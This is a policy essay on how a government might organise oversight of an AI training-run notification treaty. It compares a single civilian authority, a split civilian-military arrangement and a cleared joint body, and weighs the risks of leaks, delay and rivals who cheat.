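Britain has divided the skills needed to run an AI treaty between two offices. The Foreign Office's lawyers know treaties, and researchers at the AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, test advanced models. But companies give the institute access voluntarily, the lawyers can only advise, and neither office can order the Ministry of Defence to disclose a training run.

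The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to a working national authority. The AI Act presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. The office's staff already do much of the oversight of companies that a treaty would require, but they have no authority over any country's armed forces.

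In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department would probably negotiate a treaty and answer other governments' questions. The science ministry funds research and sets rules on research ethics. The Cyberspace Administration makes many providers of public chatbots pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, but its 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover models that aren't offered to the public, so they presumably exclude most military models.

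China's industry ministry may be the strongest civilian candidate. It already does the daily work of the country's chemical weapons authority, and it oversees the agency that took over much of the old defense industry commission's work. But the armed forces don't answer to any of these ministries, and a law implementing an AI treaty might well give the military its own role, as the export control law does.

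### Two training runs

Suppose a treaty requires each party to give the others 30 days' notice of any training run above 10^26 operations, but doesn't limit the runs. President Biden used the same threshold in a 2023 order that required American companies to report such runs to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A company plans to train its next commercial model on 100,000 chips. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, they would reach the threshold in 29 days. An intelligence agency inside the Pentagon wants to train a model on intercepted messages and drone video. It has 50,000 similar chips in a secure building, which would take 58 days to reach the same total. A government run of this size is quite plausible, since Lawrence Livermore, one of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, already has a supercomputer with more than 40,000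 processors of broadly similar power.

### One civilian authority

In the simplest design, the Commerce Department handles every notice. The company files a form listing the site, the number of chips, the dates and the total operations it expects to run. An officer multiplies the number of chips by the time to see whether that total is possible, and compares the form with sales records and the site's electricity supply. If the company has booked the chips for three months but declares only a month's worth of operations, the officer asks why. The State Department then notifies the other parties to the treaty.

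She never receives a form for the intelligence agency's run, because its managers have classified the run's existence and she isn't on the access list. She might still notice its power use, since 50,000 chips, with servers and cooling, need about 70 megawatts, roughly as much as 50,000 American homes. Sales records might also show a large delivery to a building where no one has declared a run. She therefore has more possible evidence than a chemical weapons authority has when a laboratory makes a few grams of nerve agent.

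When she asks about the building, though, the Pentagon can reply that the building is a national security matter. If the treaty has an exemption like the Council of Europe's, that reply is correct. Without an exemption, the Pentagon may be breaking the law, but she still can't enter.

### A civilian and a military office

In the second design, the Commerce Department still oversees companies, but a Pentagon treaty office, much like a compliance review group, oversees military runs. The armed forces would find this easier to accept because their secrets stay with people they already trust. The agency's managers file a classified notice, the Pentagon office checks it, and the State Department sends a short version abroad.

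The State Department has to trust the Pentagon's figures, much as Soviet diplomats had to trust the defense ministry's account of its laboratories. Like other compliance offices, the Pentagon's may answer to superiors who want the model. If its powers came from a directive like the current one on arms control, they wouldn't cover the CIA or the Livermore supercomputer.

Another problem arises when a model moves between the two offices. Suppose the company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and sells a copy to the intelligence agency, which trains it further on secret data with another 5 × 10^25. The model's training now totals 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, but even if everyone reports honestly, each office sees only a run below it. The treaty would need a rule that adds up all the training behind a model, and somebody with permission to see both numbers.

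### A cleared joint body

In the third design, Congress creates a body with staff from the State, Commerce, Energy and Defense Departments and its own engineers and lawyers. The statute forbids anyone, including the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to start a run above the threshold without a receipt from the body. It automatically puts two of the body's non-Pentagon staff on the access list of any program that plans such a run. Only the president may overrule the body, and he must do so in writing and tell the intelligence committees.

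The company files the same form as before. The intelligence agency files its notice on a secure network, and a cleared engineer and a treaty lawyer read it, visit the building and check the notice against the chips' usage logs. If the agency is further training a commercial model, they can look up how many operations the earlier training used and add them to the agency's total. The notice to other countries might state only that one government training run, using between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, will begin in March.

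There are precedents for giving outsiders this kind of access. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose cleared staff monitor safety at the Energy Department's weapons plants and laboratories. The board has a statutory right to information but can only make recommendations. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the board's access, and Congress responded by strengthening the statute the next year. The statute gave the board a stronger defense, but it might not have been enough without an interested Congress.

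Britain went further with surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, intelligence agencies must give judicial commissioners the documents and information they need. The commissioners are current or former senior judges who must approve many warrants before they take effect, and the prime minister normally can't remove one without a vote of both houses of Parliament. Neither body is responsible for stopping a weapon that its government badly wants, a job that would strain its independence more than a safety report or an ordinary warrant does.

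The agency's managers could still break the law and file nothing. The statute can make this harder by also punishing private data centers that host unregistered runs, since their owners would then want to see the receipt. Fisher's fence works best when the people who have to cooperate can be punished for it. But the agency in the example owns its chips, so the joint body would need purchase records, electricity data and a way for employees to report a hidden run.

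| Condition | One civilian authority | Civilian and military offices | Cleared joint body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Poor. It sees companies' runs, but a secret program can keep it out | Fair. The military office sees what managers report, and neither office sees everything | Good. The law puts its staff on the lists, though managers could hide a run |
| Authority | Good over companies, poor over the armed forces | Fair. An official who wants the model may also certify it | Good. A run needs a receipt unless the president overrules the body in writing |
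| Protection | Fair. Career staff have some job security, but political appointees lead them | Poor on the military side, where reviewers depend on the people they review for promotion | Fair. Reports to Congress help, but a president may still dismiss the body's head |
| Competence | Fair. It knows commercial models but not military data or uses | Fair. Each office is skilled, but a model can pass between them | Good, if it can hire engineers who don't simply share the laboratories' outlook |

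The joint body does better partly because it starts with a strong statute, which Congress might never pass. A civilian authority with cleared staff and the same right of access would do nearly as well, and two offices could handle the split run by keeping a shared register. The access rule therefore matters more than the number of offices, and the security establishment would fight it harder than any other part.

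### Leaks

The armed forces would object that a rival could use a notice to decide where to send its spies. Even a statement that a large training run begins in March would reveal something about American capabilities, and a joint body's register would be a list of the country's most important secret AI projects. The objection is reasonable, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

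Governments have accepted this kind of disclosure before. The United States and Russia agreed to notify each other before strategic missile launches, and these notices reveal when a missile will fly but not how it works. A notice about AI could likewise leave out the data, the purpose and the exact site.

The register is harder to protect. Splitting it among staff who each know only a few programs would limit what one spy could steal, but then nobody could add up the training behind a model that had passed through several programs. At least one or two people would have to see every total, and a government would have to accept the risk that one of them is a spy.

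### Delay

A 30-day notice period need not delay an agency, although it sounds like the kind of obstacle that Hegseth tells officials to remove in his AI strategy. It applies to training a model, not to installing one that a company has already released. Somebody has to arrange chips and electricity long before a two-month training run begins, so an agency could give notice when it books them.

The receipt is more of a problem, because an office that can withhold one can also delay it. A statute could let the run begin if the office hasn't issued a receipt within ten days, and let the president waive the notice period in an emergency. Each exception gives a leader another way around the office. Reporting the number of waivers to Congress would at least show whether they had become routine.

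### Rivals who cheat

The most serious objection is that an honest office restrains only its own country. An American officer thinking of the Soviet biological weapons program could fairly ask why he should report his training runs if his Chinese counterpart reports only some of them. Bessent has called America's technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume the other is hiding chips.

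Evidence about China has to come from sources such as chip sales, satellites, inspectors and defectors, so no design for an American office can answer this. A 70-megawatt building is fairly easy to find at present, but this may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, in two years the same ability would take about a ninth of the computing, and a secret project could get by with eight megawatts. The treaty's threshold would have to fall as well, which would bring in many more ordinary companies and laboratories.

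How much cheating matters depends on what the treaty requires. If it only requires countries to give notice of training runs, a country that reports honestly while its rival hides a few runs loses some secrecy but can keep training whatever it likes. Under a ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose, the honest country would have stopped while its rival continued. Its armed forces would then have a much stronger case for a secret program of their own, and a compliance office trying to refuse them would have very little to offer in return.
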